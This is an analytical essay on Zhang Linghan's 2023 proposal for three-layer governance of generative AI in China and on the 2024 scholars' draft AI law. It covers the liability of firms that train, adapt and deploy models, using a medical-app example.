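# Zhang Linghan's proposal for tiered governance of generative AI in China

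## China's rules in 2023 and why Zhang thought they did not fit generative AI

In July 2023, the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan proposed regulating generative AI through tiered governance (分层治理, also translated as "layered" or "hierarchical" governance). The proposal appeared in *The Legal Positioning and Hierarchical Governance of Generative AI* (生成式人工智能的法律定位與分層治理, *Modern Law Science* 现代法学, 2023, no. 4, pp. 126–141). Chinese law already had rules for companies that run online services and for people who publish content. Zhang argued that it had no suitable place for the models behind those services, and that it should treat the model itself as a new object of regulation.

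Zhang is a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, where she directs the Institute for AI Law and Governance. TIME's profile *Zhang Linghan* (2024) lists her as an expert member of committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI, and the first-named author of a draft AI law that scholars circulated in 2024. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that provisions in the regulations often originate in work by academics and think tanks, and he counted Zhang among the notable scholars in the debate.

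### From a general model to an app

An app that tutors Chinese students in politics, for example, starts with a foundation model (基础模型), which a developer trains on an enormous body of raw text without any particular school subject in mind. In *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设*, a study of competition between such models, Chen Bing and Dong Siyan (2025) describe these models as supplying the most basic AI capability, usable in many fields.

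A second team then adapts the model to the subject. Zhang Guoqi and Duan Ganghui (2026), in *从“通用”到“垂直”*, describe this step for "ideological and political education". They recommend starting with a complete general model, drawing out what it already contains on the subject, feeding in further material and using expert evaluation to improve its performance, because this route takes less skill and computing power. The result is a specialized model (专业模型), which the English abstract of Zhang Linghan's article calls a "professional model".

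Finally, a company puts the specialized model into an app, the service application (服务应用), and a student can type in a question for the first time. One firm may do all three jobs, or they may be split among three firms. When the app gives a bad answer, the fault may lie in the original training, the adaptation or the way the company runs the app, and a regulator has to decide whom to hold responsible.

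### The rules Zhang faced

In 2023, China had no general AI law, only a series of narrower rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued these rules, most of them jointly with other ministries.

| Rules | Signed or published | In force | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Online services that select or rank content by algorithm |
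| Provisions on deep synthesis | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Providers of services that generate or alter content, their technical supporters, and users |
| Draft measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | Never, as a draft | Whoever develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China |
| Interim Measures on generative AI services | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Whoever uses generative AI to offer the public in China a service that generates content |

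The provisions on recommendation algorithms grew out of the party-state's worry about news feeds. They required platforms to be able to intervene manually in lists of "hot topics" and gave users the right to switch recommendations off (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). The provisions also created the algorithm registry, a government database. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilize people must file information there and assess their own security.

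Concern about deepfakes prompted China's deep synthesis provisions (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定). "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using deep learning to generate or alter content. Providers must label synthetic content, review user inputs and the service's outputs, and keep the service free of fake news. Article 7 places the main responsibility for information security on the service provider. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang later called the provider the "regulatory nexus" because it must also manage its technology suppliers and users.

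The CAC and its partner ministries signed these provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On paper they covered most generative AI, but Sheehan reports that CAC officials judged them insufficient. Labels suit fake videos better than chatbot text, the technology was becoming general-purpose, and the provisions applied only to services delivered over the internet. The CAC responded with the severe April 2023 draft, which would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and the accuracy of whatever the model generated, which no developer of a language model could promise.

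The final Interim Measures (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023) were milder. The draft, as quoted in PwC's commentary *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), had applied to anyone "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public. The CAC removed "developing" and, in Article 2 of the final version, excluded companies, universities, research institutes, industry bodies and cultural institutions that do not offer their generative AI to the public in China. The Measures therefore do not cover the firm that trains the foundation model under the tutoring app while the model stays in the laboratory. They also would not cover a school that used the same model only to help its own staff write lessons. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, thought the change greatly reduced the burden on firms still developing a model.

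The draft had also required a CAC security assessment before any public launch. The final text keeps that requirement only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). According to PwC, the CAC also removed the draft's fines. PwC adds that under the final text, regulators lean towards ordering a correction first and suspend a service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

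Zhang could hardly have taken this final text into account. The CAC approved it on 23 May 2023 but published it only on 13 July, the same month as the journal issue containing her article. She could draw on both sets of provisions and the April draft. Her criticism applies to the framework as it stood that spring, before the CAC narrowed it.

### Three legal roles and the developer of a foundation model

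Zhang's first objection is that the existing framework sorts companies into technical supporters, service providers and content producers, which leaves no suitable legal position for an industry made up of foundation models, specialized models and service applications.

The deep synthesis provisions distinguish the service provider, who offers the generating service, from the technical supporter, who supplies its technology. The term "content producer" comes from 2020 provisions on online content, which apply it to anyone who creates, copies or publishes information online. A content producer is directly liable for unlawful content, while a service provider has traditionally been liable only if it knew or should have known of the content.

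Suppose the tutoring app falsely tells a student that a living historian committed a crime. The developer of the foundation model has never dealt with the student. It seems to be a technical supporter, since it supplies technology to the company that runs the app. Under the deep synthesis provisions, supporters must carry out security assessments and make filings in the registry, but the main responsibility stays with the provider. That division makes sense for a face-swapping tool inside a video app, where the provider can see what the tool does. It makes less sense here, because the developer's training did much to determine what the app can say, and the company running the app may be unable to change it. The same model may also be used in a hundred other products whose providers know nothing of each other.

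Treating the developer as a service provider raises a different problem. The label fits a firm that runs its own chatbot on its own model. According to the Library of Congress, the Interim Measures also define providers to include those who offer generative AI through a programmable interface, which lets one company's software use another's model. The developer of the model behind the tutoring app may therefore count as a provider. Yet many of a provider's duties assume direct contact with users, such as handling their complaints, protecting their personal information and suspending those who break the law. The company running the app can carry out these duties, but the developer mostly cannot.

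The category of content producer is the hardest to apply to the developer. Nobody there wrote the sentence about the historian or chose to publish it, and the student's question helped to produce it. But the developer is more than a host, because the sentence did not exist until the model generated it. The Interim Measures nonetheless give service providers the responsibilities of content producers, along with duties that resemble a platform's, which are to stop unlawful output, remove it and retrain the model. Later legal writing has struggled with the same mixture of roles. *The Assumption and Limitation of Indirect Infringement Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Provider* (2024) treats the provider as both content producer and platform manager. *Deconstructing the Framework and Reconstructing the Regulatory Regime*, another article on liability, argues that the traditional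 classes of network service provider cannot accommodate a business that is technically neutral in one respect and involved in making the content in another.

Zhang's diagnosis is stronger where the rules give duties to a company that cannot carry them out, or give only a supporter's obligations to the company best able to prevent a harm. Both can happen when one firm builds the model and another runs the service. Overlap between roles would be a weak objection on its own, because the law can already deal with a newspaper that is both a publisher and, when it hosts readers' comments, a platform.

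This also helps explain why she proposed a new object of regulation rather than a fourth role. A company's role depends on what it does in a particular service, while the same foundation model can underlie many services. Zhang herself argues that the law should follow the industry's technical logic and the model's place in digital production. She would set different rules for each of the three layers.

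The Interim Measures went only a little way in this direction. The official questions and answers on the Measures (《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问) define generative AI technology as models that can generate content, together with related technology. The Measures also require foundation models to come from lawful sources, but that duty falls on the provider who uses the model. In her 2026 article, Zhang describes the Measures as aimed mainly at the service layer, with room left for development at the model level.

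### Tools made for feeds and deepfakes

Zhang's second complaint is that the older regulatory tools are hard to apply to generative AI because of how it spreads content and because of its technical metrics. She states this in general terms, but the tools in force in early 2023 suggest what she meant.

A recommendation feed shows the same item to many people, so a regulator who dislikes a story can have the platform remove it from the list of hot topics. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, so regulators have no such list to correct. The registry also fits generative AI poorly because its basic unit is the individual algorithm. Sheehan mentions companies that had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. With foundation models, one model supports many apps, and officials would learn little about its use in a bank from a filing about its use in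 a tutoring app.

Zhang Xin (2023) gives a fuller account of the technical side in *Algorithmic governance Challenges and Governance Supervision in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published one issue earlier in the same journal. She argues that the models' scale, number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), ease of extension and range of uses strain transparency, fairness and accountability, the three core principles of algorithm regulation.

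Later events supported this second complaint less than the first. The CAC carried the registry and the labelling duty over into the Interim Measures, and by 2026 Zhang was calling the labelling regime a "cornerstone" of China's approach to AI content. *Logical Updating and Institutional Optimisation of Artificial Intelligence Generated Content Labeling System* (2024) more convincingly separates the old tools that failed from those that needed rebuilding. It argues that the methods regulators developed for sorting users' own posts have failed, and that labelling should become the core of the system.

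### Whether existing law was enough

Zhang Xin agreed that the framework fitted badly but proposed a different remedy. She classed the European Union's approach as based on risk, the American one as based on applications and the Chinese one as based on subjects, meaning the kinds of actor that the rules address. She argued that all three date from an era of narrow AI and suit general-purpose models poorly. Her remedy, "governance-oriented regulation", calls for more open coordination of regulatory powers, a wider mix of methods, and measures compatible with one another. It concerns how the state regulates, while Zhang Linghan's concerns what it regulates. The two could be combined, though better coordination between ministries would not by itself settle which duties fall on the developer whose model the tutoring app uses.

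Guo Chunzhen (2023), in *The Coherent Legal Governance of Generative AI*, argued that the existing legal system could deal with most of the legal questions generative AI raises. For urgent problems on which the law has no clear provision, he proposed "coherent governance", which aligns state law, administrative regulation and technical measures, including the use of AI and blockchain to police AI. By contrast, Yuan Zeng (2024), in *Infrastructure for Generative AI Governance*, argued that existing law could no longer deal with new problems in intellectual property, criminal law and data, and that regulators had focused on algorithms while neglecting the overall duties of the companies responsible.

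Xiong Qi's (2025) analysis of copyright liability in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* largely supports Guo's position. Xiong concedes that Chinese rules on generative AI fail to separate providing content from providing a service. He still places generative AI platforms among the existing "network service providers", because courts have long dealt with new kinds of intermediary by analogy with the rules for companies that store users' files. A judge can therefore decide who is liable to an author for a copied work without any new category.

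Xiong's remedies, however, run into the problem Zhang identified. If a particular prompt reliably reproduces an infringing work, he would include changing the model's parameters among the measures the law can require of the platform. A firm that runs its own model can do that, but the company behind the tutoring app uses another firm's model through an interface and has no access to the parameters. A court relying on the analogy with file storage would have no clear way to hold the model's developer responsible for changing them.

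## The three layers and the rules Zhang proposed for each

Zhang proposed making the model itself an object of law so that regulation would reach the developer behind an app. Some duties would concern the model, whatever product it ends up in. Companies would still carry every duty, and the model would not become a legal person that someone could sue. The law treats cars similarly. Manufacturers must meet requirements for the vehicle, and drivers must meet separate ones.

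Other scholars made similar arguments. Zhou Hui's (2024) study of how foundation-model companies manage safety, *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理*, cites Zhang's article for the view that these models need their own regulation. Qin Ruibiao (2024) argues in *Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models* that the Interim Measures still rely on tools from before companies sold access to one large model for many different uses.

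In the abstract of her article, Zhang gives each layer a guiding idea and one or two tools but no detailed rules, so how the tools would apply to a particular firm is open to interpretation. Suppose company A trains a foundation model, company B adapts it for medicine, and company C runs an app in which patients ask about their symptoms.

| Layer | Firm | Guiding idea | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | A | Development | Legal rules for a new kind of digital infrastructure |
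| Specialized model | B | Prudence and tolerance (审慎包容) | Grading and categorization; a safe harbor |
| Service application | C | Agile governance | Fault tolerance |

### Foundation models as infrastructure

Zhang calls foundation models "new digital infrastructure" for two reasons. They can serve any industry, so A's model could work in a hospital, a bank and a school. They also produce both content for people and synthetic data, which developers use to train or test other systems. A's model might answer a patient's question through C's app and also write thousands of invented consultations that B uses to train its medical model. A mistake in A's model could then reach B through both the model B adapts and the synthetic data.

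The second ground is more distinctive, since plenty of office software also works in every industry but isn't called infrastructure. Neither ground shows that users depend on any one model as a town depends on its water main. Zhou reports that more than 330 foundation models were known by April 2024, over 120 of them released since the previous September, so B could have picked another supplier. Once B has adapted A's model, though, switching means redoing much of the work, which makes B more dependent on that model than it was when choosing.

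Zhang concludes from the infrastructure argument that the rules for this layer should promote development. This seems to mean that the state would help firms like A obtain computing power and data, and would be reluctant to put obstacles in the way of new models. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?", 2024), she also argues that the law's goal should be to promote development.

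But infrastructure status can justify burdens as well as support. A power company cannot cut off a customer without good reason, and China's Cybersecurity Law already puts extra security duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure". In *对象化数智劳动*, a Marxist analysis of large models, Wen Xu (2025) sees a contradiction between the models' public character as infrastructure and their ownership by private monopolies. Wang Lei (2026) argues in *生成式人工智能垄断风险及其合作监管* that restricting access to foundation models is one of the main forms of monopoly in generative AI. Wang proposes that large technology companies regulate themselves, supervised by the competition authority. If A also sold a medical model, it might want to refuse access to B, and a regulator that treated foundation models as infrastructure would have a reason to stop it.

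Zhang's best reply is that "development" can mean the development of the whole industry rather than of company A. A duty to give B access on fair terms would then fit her aim. This reply works, but it makes the guiding idea much less informative, because a legislator could cite development as a reason either to relieve A of duties or to add them.

Some developers avoid the access problem by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026) argues that China should turn this practice into infrastructure open to all. B would then no longer need A's permission, but A could no longer correct the copy B had downloaded.

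Zhou raises a harder problem for light regulation at this layer, which is that every application inherits the defects of its foundation model. If A's model understates the dangers of a common painkiller, the same mistake can reach C's patients and the users of every other health product built on the model. Checking the products one by one would be slow and would not fix the model.

Zhou also doesn't expect companies like A to deal with all of this voluntarily. They have strong commercial reasons to stop plainly illegal output and leaks of personal data, but weak ones to look for subtle bias that nobody complains about. He points to the Model AI Law 2.0, a rival academic draft that he helped to write and that has no legal force. It would require developers of foundation models to set up systems to manage risks, models and data, and to commit the necessary resources to safety. The Model AI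 Law also proposes licences for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

A defender of Zhang can answer that A cannot foresee every use of its model. Zhou himself calls assessing every possible use a huge challenge. In discussing misuse across fields, he describes someone using a model built for everyday conversation to get medical advice. B knows that its customers are in medicine and can test for medical mistakes, which is a good reason to make B responsible for those tests. But A should still test for faults that would matter in any use, such as leaking personal data from the training material. Zhang's first layer therefore needs some safety duties to meet Zhou's objection. A development-oriented law could include them, provided that legislators did not take "development" to mean leaving A unregulated.

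### Grading specialized models

Zhang would regulate firm B at the second layer, where she also divides systems by grade and category. A layer is a stage of production, a grade reflects how much harm a system could do, and a category is its field of use. B's medical model and another firm's model for writing birthday cards belong to the same layer, but a regulator would be unlikely to put them in the same grade.

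The English word "tiered" blurs this difference because translators use it for both meanings. For example, the World Internet Conference describes China's legislation under the heading "Categorisation and Tiered Regulation", where "tiered" seems to mean grades. A reader who took Zhang's "tiered governance" in that sense would wrongly think she ranked the layers by danger, with foundation models at one end and apps at the other.

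Grading suits this layer because the model's purpose is clear by then. A regulator can only guess how people will use A's model, while B's model has a specific field, likely users and known ways of going wrong. This also answers part of Qin's criticism that risk grading is among the tools that fit large general-purpose models badly. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, similarly argues that laws organized around lists of risks treat AI as uniform and overlook differences of stage, capability and setting. Combining layers with grades would at least take stage and setting into account.

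Zhang's abstract does not specify who would assign the grades or by what measure. It is also unclear what would happen when a model is used outside the field it was graded for. An insurer could use B's medical model to decide whom to cover, and a grade based on advice to patients would be of little use in judging the risk of that use.

### A safe harbor, and for whom

The safe harbor comes from copyright law. As Xiong recounts, the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects online services that transmit, temporarily store, host or link to other people's material. China copied these four categories and later put a broader version of the rule into its Civil Code. Typically, a site that hosts users' videos is not liable for a pirated film if it did not know about the film and removes it after the owner gives notice.

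Zhang proposes a safe harbor for the specialized-model layer, under which a company would not have to answer for the wrongs of "others." Those others could be the company that supplied it with a flawed model or a company that misused its sound one. In her abstract, Zhang calls for "reasonable" rules but does not name the conditions a company would have to meet to be protected.

Most of the later debate concerns the company that deals with users, company C in the example. Xiong compares such companies to file storage services, which would bring them under the existing safe harbor, and also to search engines. He argues that the user's prompt starts the process, the output is not on the company's server beforehand, and the company delivers it to one person instead of publishing it. He adds that a company running its service on someone else's model takes no part in the generation. It would lose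 protection if it steered users towards infringing prompts.

Xiong would also require the company, after a valid notice, to label the parts of an output that draw on another person's work. He would not require it to adjust the model's parameters in advance, because developers cannot yet explain why an output resembles a particular work. The usual filters are also of limited help, because they compare an upload with the digital fingerprint of a known work, whereas a model generates new material.

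Wang and Gu (2026), in *Typological Reconstruction of Safe Harbor Rules for Generative AI Service Providers*, reject a uniform rule. They sort outputs by how far the model has moved from what the user put in:

- "Doppelganger content" barely changes the user's input and carries a high risk of infringement. The provider must warn users of the risk and block such content promptly.
- "Accompanying content" expresses the input differently, and its risk is uncertain. The provider must respond to notices, with stronger measures for repeated infringement.
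- "Native content" transforms the input independently. Here the provider should be liable only if it actually knew of the infringement, and courts should be strict about inferring knowledge from obvious warning signs.

Wang and Gu's scheme is fairer to a company whose model rarely copies anything, but someone has to classify the outputs, and one model may produce all three kinds. It also moves further from Zhang's proposal, which grades whole models rather than single outputs. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* reports that an updated academic draft would strengthen the safe harbor for service providers, the firms in C's position. Chinese courts have disagreed about whether such firms provide content or only a service.

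All of these proposals concern infringement, chiefly of copyright, where a late correction still helps. A patient who takes the wrong dose on the app's advice may be in hospital before anyone can send a notice. The search-engine analogy is also weaker here, because the app generates the dosing advice itself instead of linking to a page someone else wrote.

For medicine, then, a safe harbor would have to depend mainly on whether B, before release, tested the model on realistic cases, told C about the limits it found and had a way to correct mistakes. This may be the best case for Zhang's unusual placement, because B can do these things and C often cannot. The grade could determine how demanding the conditions are, so a firm whose model writes birthday cards might need only to answer complaints.

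### Quick rules and forgiven mistakes

C falls under agile governance, in which officials regulate quickly and revise the rules as problems appear. If patients began to treat the app's suggestions as diagnoses, a regulator could order a clearer warning within weeks, see whether it helped and then change the order. In a 2026 essay, Zhang similarly describes Chinese regulation as "small, fast and targeted", and suggests that good governance may depend less on a grand design than on responding to risks as they emerge. That view fits her third layer better than it fits a plan that assigns the whole industry to layers in advance.

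Fault tolerance means reducing or waiving penalties for errors that a firm makes despite reasonable care. Unlike a safe harbor, it covers the firm's own errors. It makes sense to pair it with agile governance because when rules change often, careful firms will sometimes break them by accident, and heavy fines would punish them for bad luck.

The objection is that tolerating firms' errors can endanger patients. *How to Resolve the Collingridge Dilemma in Generative Artificial Intelligence Regulation?* (2025) identifies a conflict between taking precautions for safety and tolerating innovators' errors. The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators know too little about a technology while it is easy to change, and by the time they know more, it is hard to change. The article proposes combining room for trial and error with clearly defined duties, participation by those affected, and oversight.

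Defined duties matter most for C, because nobody can judge whether it took reasonable care without knowing what care required. A supervised trial would supply that standard, with a regulator limiting the number of patients and agreeing beforehand which errors it will excuse. Fault tolerance should also cover only the state's own penalties. If a regulator waives C's fine, the injured patient has still lost wages and may still need treatment, so the waiver is no reason to deny compensation. Zhang's abstract does not make clear whether fault tolerance would also excuse C from compensating the patient.

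### When one firm does everything, or B changes the model

If A trains the foundation model, adapts it for medicine and runs the patient app itself, the layers still apply as long as they attach to activities rather than companies. A would have three sets of duties, and a regulator could examine its medical model without treating the whole business as infrastructure. But the safe harbor would protect A less, because it could no longer blame a supplier for a flawed model or a customer for misusing a sound one. It could blame only its users for their own wrongs. A would also find it harder to show reasonable care, since it could have corrected a fault at any of the three stages.

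A different change of facts makes the scheme harder to apply. In this version, A trains its model to refuse questions about dangerous doses and to send people to a doctor. B then fine-tunes the model, training it further on material from one field. Zhou explains that this adjusts some of the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the new task. B uses doctors' notes, which are full of doses, because it wants a model that clinicians will find useful. The adapted model answers the questions that A's model refused, and C offers it to patients.

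Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that liability should follow control over fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do and what it refuses. In Zhang's view, the law should therefore not treat what B did as ordinary use of A's model. B would owe a duty of care throughout the process, would have to disclose risks and keep records, and would be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable. B could hardly claim a safe harbor on these facts, because its own fine-tuning caused the loss of refusals.

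The other two firms might still share the blame. If B told C that the model was for clinicians only, C took the greater risk by giving it to patients. Whether A is to blame depends on facts outside the layers, such as whether it knew how easily its safeguards could be removed and whether it warned B.

Zhang Linghan's scheme handles this better than the three older legal roles, since it at least gives B its own layer. It still needs a rule for how large a change must be before responsibility moves from A to B. Leyi Zhang finds the beginnings of such a rule in the European Union AI Act's doctrine of "substantial modification", but no equivalent in China's rules on generative AI.

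### Other scholars' layers

Liu Xuerong (2024), in *From illegal to legal*, uses the same three layers, with the same names, to assign liability. After an accident, Liu would separate the firms involved and trace responsibility back through the layers. An inquiry into the wrong dose would start with C's app, move to B's fine-tuning and reach A only if the cause lay there. Zhang's guiding ideas lack such a procedure for working out which firm was at fault. The procedure depends on records that B and C may have no reason to keep unless the law requires it. Liu also adds technical tools for supervision, including machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular material from a trained model.

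Su Yu (2024), in *大型语言模型的法律风险与治理路径*, recommended a similar combination of layered, agile governance and prudent, tolerant supervision for large language models. Others use "layer" differently. Zhang Shuhua and Zhang Xiatian (2025), in *生成式人工智能的智慧监管*, also call generative AI a new kind of infrastructure, but they sort its risks into four layers: inputs (such as data and computing power), technology, content and industry. Wang Lei's layers are infrastructure, development and deployment. A list of risks by layer helps an official decide what to look for, while Zhang Linghan's layers are more useful for deciding which company to contact, at least when A, B and C are separate firms.

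## The scholars' draft AI Law of 2024 compared with the article

On 16 March 2024, eight months after Zhang's article appeared, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". Writing it required Zhang to turn her article's ideas into statutory language. The draft has 96 articles and seven named drafters. Six are academics: Zhang, Yang Jianjun, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben. The seventh, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute.

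The draft has no official status. Such drafts sometimes influence Chinese legislation, but not reliably. In *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, Webster and Zhou recall a 2005 scholars' draft of a privacy law, little of which appears in the statute that took effect in 2021.

Every tool from the 2023 article reappears in the draft, but most of them now apply to different firms.

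| Tool in the 2023 article | Layer in 2023 | Provision in the draft | Whom it covers now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for development | Foundation models | Arts. 15–17, 19, 24 | Mainly developers |
| Grading and categorization | Specialized models | Art. 61 | All AI |
| Safe harbor | Specialized models | Art. 87 | Providers of AI services |
| Fault tolerance | Service applications | Arts. 66, 93 | Developers and providers, and in part users |

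### Why the drafters put development first

In "What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?", Zhang recommends a statute of general provisions that legislators would improve step by step, since the future of the technology is uncertain. She also wrote for *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility", May 2024), a forum in Beihang University's social science journal to which six of the seven drafters contributed. There she describes China as a "leading chaser" in AI and repeats the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She therefore argues that the law should lighten AI providers' duties, tolerate some of their errors and exempt them from some liability.

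Cheng reports in the forum that Chinese developers train their models mostly on foreign open-source datasets because copyright keeps them from using much of the best Chinese material, including the academic database CNKI. Article 24 of the draft responds to this. Company A, which trains the foundation model in the medical example, could use copyrighted textbooks without permission or payment if its purpose differed from the original one and it did not interfere with the books' normal use or unreasonably harm their copyright owners. It would also have to mark the source conspicuously. This could be the hardest condition to meet, because Article 24 does not specify where the mark should go when a model has been trained on millions of documents.

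In its other development provisions, the draft mostly uses "infrastructure" to mean computing power, whereas Zhang's 2023 article applied the word to the foundation model itself. Article 15 has the state build computing infrastructure, and Article 16 promises smaller firms access to public computing platforms. If the operator of a computing center can no longer run it, the provincial authorities may appoint another.

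The draft supports foundation models without imposing such public-service duties, so "development" mostly means helping A rather than making it share. Article 17 provides for support to firms that develop these models and for industry bodies to draw up a catalog of recommended models. Article 19 provides support for open-source projects. If A refused to supply company B, which adapts the model for medicine, B could rely on little except Article 5's general ban on "unreasonable differential treatment".

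### Developers, providers and users

The draft has no tier for specialized models. Article 94 divides actors into developers, providers and users, and B fits all three descriptions because it uses A's model, develops a medical one and provides it to company C, which runs the patient app. Zheng accepts this kind of overlap. In a 2025 article on the legal position of AI users, he argues that the law should focus on the act of use and that a user can become a developer or provider.

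Overlapping roles cause little trouble when each duty is tied to an activity, but the draft barely addresses adaptation as a separate activity. If B fine-tunes A's model and it stops refusing to discuss dangerous doses, the closest rule is Article 42, which requires developers and providers to assess risks before they offer a product and again after any significant change. B would have to work out for itself that it should test for lost refusals.

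Han's essay in the forum contradicts Zhang's central claim of 2023 less than it seems to. Han argues that the law can govern only people's conduct, not technology as such, so an AI law should deal with the development, provision and use of AI products and services. But Zhang's scheme also put every duty on a company, and the draft still singles out foundation models in Articles 50 and 90, which set special rules for them whatever product they end up in.

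The Interim Measures apply to a developer only once it serves the public. Han also wants the law to cover development if the result is meant for other people, but not pure research. Such a developer would then come under the law while still training its model, which addresses Zhang's earlier complaint that the developer had no proper legal position.

The draft extends grading to all AI. Under Article 61, the responsible ministries would grade systems by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm they could do to national security, the public interest or people's rights. They would revise the standards as technology and uses changed. The draft thus specifies who assigns the grades, which the abstract of the 2023 article did not, but it does not define the boundaries between them. Zhang defends the changing standards as a form of agile governance, an idea the 2023 article applied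 to the service layer. Article 4 also makes "inclusive and prudential supervision", which is close to her earlier motto for specialized models, a principle for all AI.

### Critical AI

The largest change concerns the most powerful foundation models. Article 50 creates a class called critical AI (关键人工智能), which includes:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
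- foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations add.

If A's model entered this class, A would have to set up a dedicated security body and publish the contact details of the person responsible. As a provider, it would have to register within seven working days of the official notice. It would have to assess the model's risks every year, itself or through an outside firm, fix any problems it found and report to the regulator. It would also have to set up a way to disclose risks to users, prepare an emergency plan for incidents and report a merger or closure (Arts. 51–57). Regulators could inspect the model at random under Article 62.

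The draft places the heaviest duties on the biggest foundation models. Zhang presents this as a continuation of the development-first approach of 2023, though it looks like a reversal. In the forum she argues that concentrating duties on critical AI frees ordinary developers to get on with their work. Cheng points to similar choices abroad: the European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those that pose systemic risk, and the American executive order of 2023 imposed mandatory disclosure only on models more capable than GPT-4.

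Zhang's defense holds for the industry as a whole. A small developer gains from a rule that leaves it mostly alone, and even A needs no one's approval before it starts training. The duties are also roughly those Zhou Hui called for in objecting to light regulation. But "development" no longer describes how the law would treat a firm of A's size, so it is more accurate to say that the draft corrects the first layer than that it completes it.

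Relief for ordinary AI would also do little for medical AI. B's model and C's app can both endanger a patient's life, so regulators could class them as critical regardless of their size. If they did, all three firms in the chain would have the extra duties.

The threshold for foundation models also has a gap. The draft gives no figures for computing power, parameters or scale of use, and does not make clear whether a model must be large on all three. A developer knows the first two before release, but the scale of use only afterwards. If a model has to meet all three, it cannot be classed as critical until many people already depend on it. Article 77 partly fills the gap by requiring developers of general-purpose AI, whatever its size, to assess safety regularly and report the results.

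### Who pays for the wrong dose

Suppose C's app tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. Under Article 85, a provider is liable if it failed in its duties under the law. If regulators have classed the app as critical AI, C is liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. C would struggle to prove this if no doctor was involved, because Article 72 requires medical licenses and allows AI decisions only as a reference for medical work.

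B's position is less clear. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* describes the presumption of fault as falling on developers, but Article 85 names only providers, so B would face the presumption if selling a model to C counts as "providing" it. The patient might also use Article 88, which allows claims against the producer and seller of a defective AI product. The same article lets a provider that has paid recover the money from them. But the draft does not define "AI product", so a court would have to decide whether a model that C accesses over the internet is one.

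The safe harbor in Article 87 would not help C here, because it covers cases where a user uses an AI service to wrong someone else, such as a patient who has the app write a false accusation against a doctor. In that example, the doctor could send C a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. C would have to forward the notice to the patient and act in time, perhaps by blocking the prompt or closing the account. If C did not, it would share liability for the additional harm. If C already knew of the wrong, or should have known, and did nothing, it would be liable together with the patient for all the harm.

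Cheng explains that the protection moved to firms like C because legislators tend to put liability on the service provider, which often has little control over the model. This is a good argument, but it applies at least as strongly to the case of the wrong dose, where C gets no protection.

**A's model is closed.** Under Article 90, whoever builds on a foundation model, here B or C, is normally responsible for the resulting violations. A becomes jointly and severally liable, meaning the patient can claim the full amount from it, only if it knew or should have known that B or C was using the model for illegal activities and failed to act. For example, if a hospital had warned A that C was handing out prescriptions without a license, A would have to act, such as by cutting off C's access.

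Article 90 fits badly when the mistake comes from A's own training. B and C may have done nothing illegal, so there would be no wrongdoing for A to know about. Read alone, Article 90 would leave the loss with the firms that relied on A's model. It is better read as governing only A's liability for other people's wrongs, while Article 85 still applies to A's own failures as a provider, such as skipping the yearly assessment. Zhang's summary in the forum, that the foundation-model provider owes an "appropriate" duty of care, is compatible with this reading, but the draft should state it explicitly.

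Article 90 also requires A to sign a contract with B that sets out permitted uses, the handling of risks and legal liability. A could use the contract to forbid B from removing the refusals. Any derived use is enough to move responsibility to B under Article 90, however little B changes the model. This makes the rule simple to apply, but it also means that responsibility moves regardless of where the fault arose.

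If A's model is open-source, A escapes joint liability under Article 90 even if it knows what C is doing. If the model is also free, Article 95 exempts it from the law altogether, however large it is, so A no longer has to carry out yearly assessments or have an emergency plan. If A publishes the weights but charges for them, it would seem to keep the duties of critical AI while still avoiding joint liability. C remains liable to the patient in either case.

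Han defends the exemption by arguing that an open-source developer cannot effectively control what others do with its model, and that extra duties would damage the open-source community. Yao (2026), in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, similarly argues that foundation-model developers do not bear unlimited joint liability anywhere, and that problems with a freely downloaded model are hard to trace back to the developer. These arguments support excusing A from policing C, but they do not justify excusing A from testing a very large model before release, when A still has full control over it. The exemption is therefore broader than the reasons for it, and it matters most for the models that Article 50 was written to cover.

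### Fines and forgiveness

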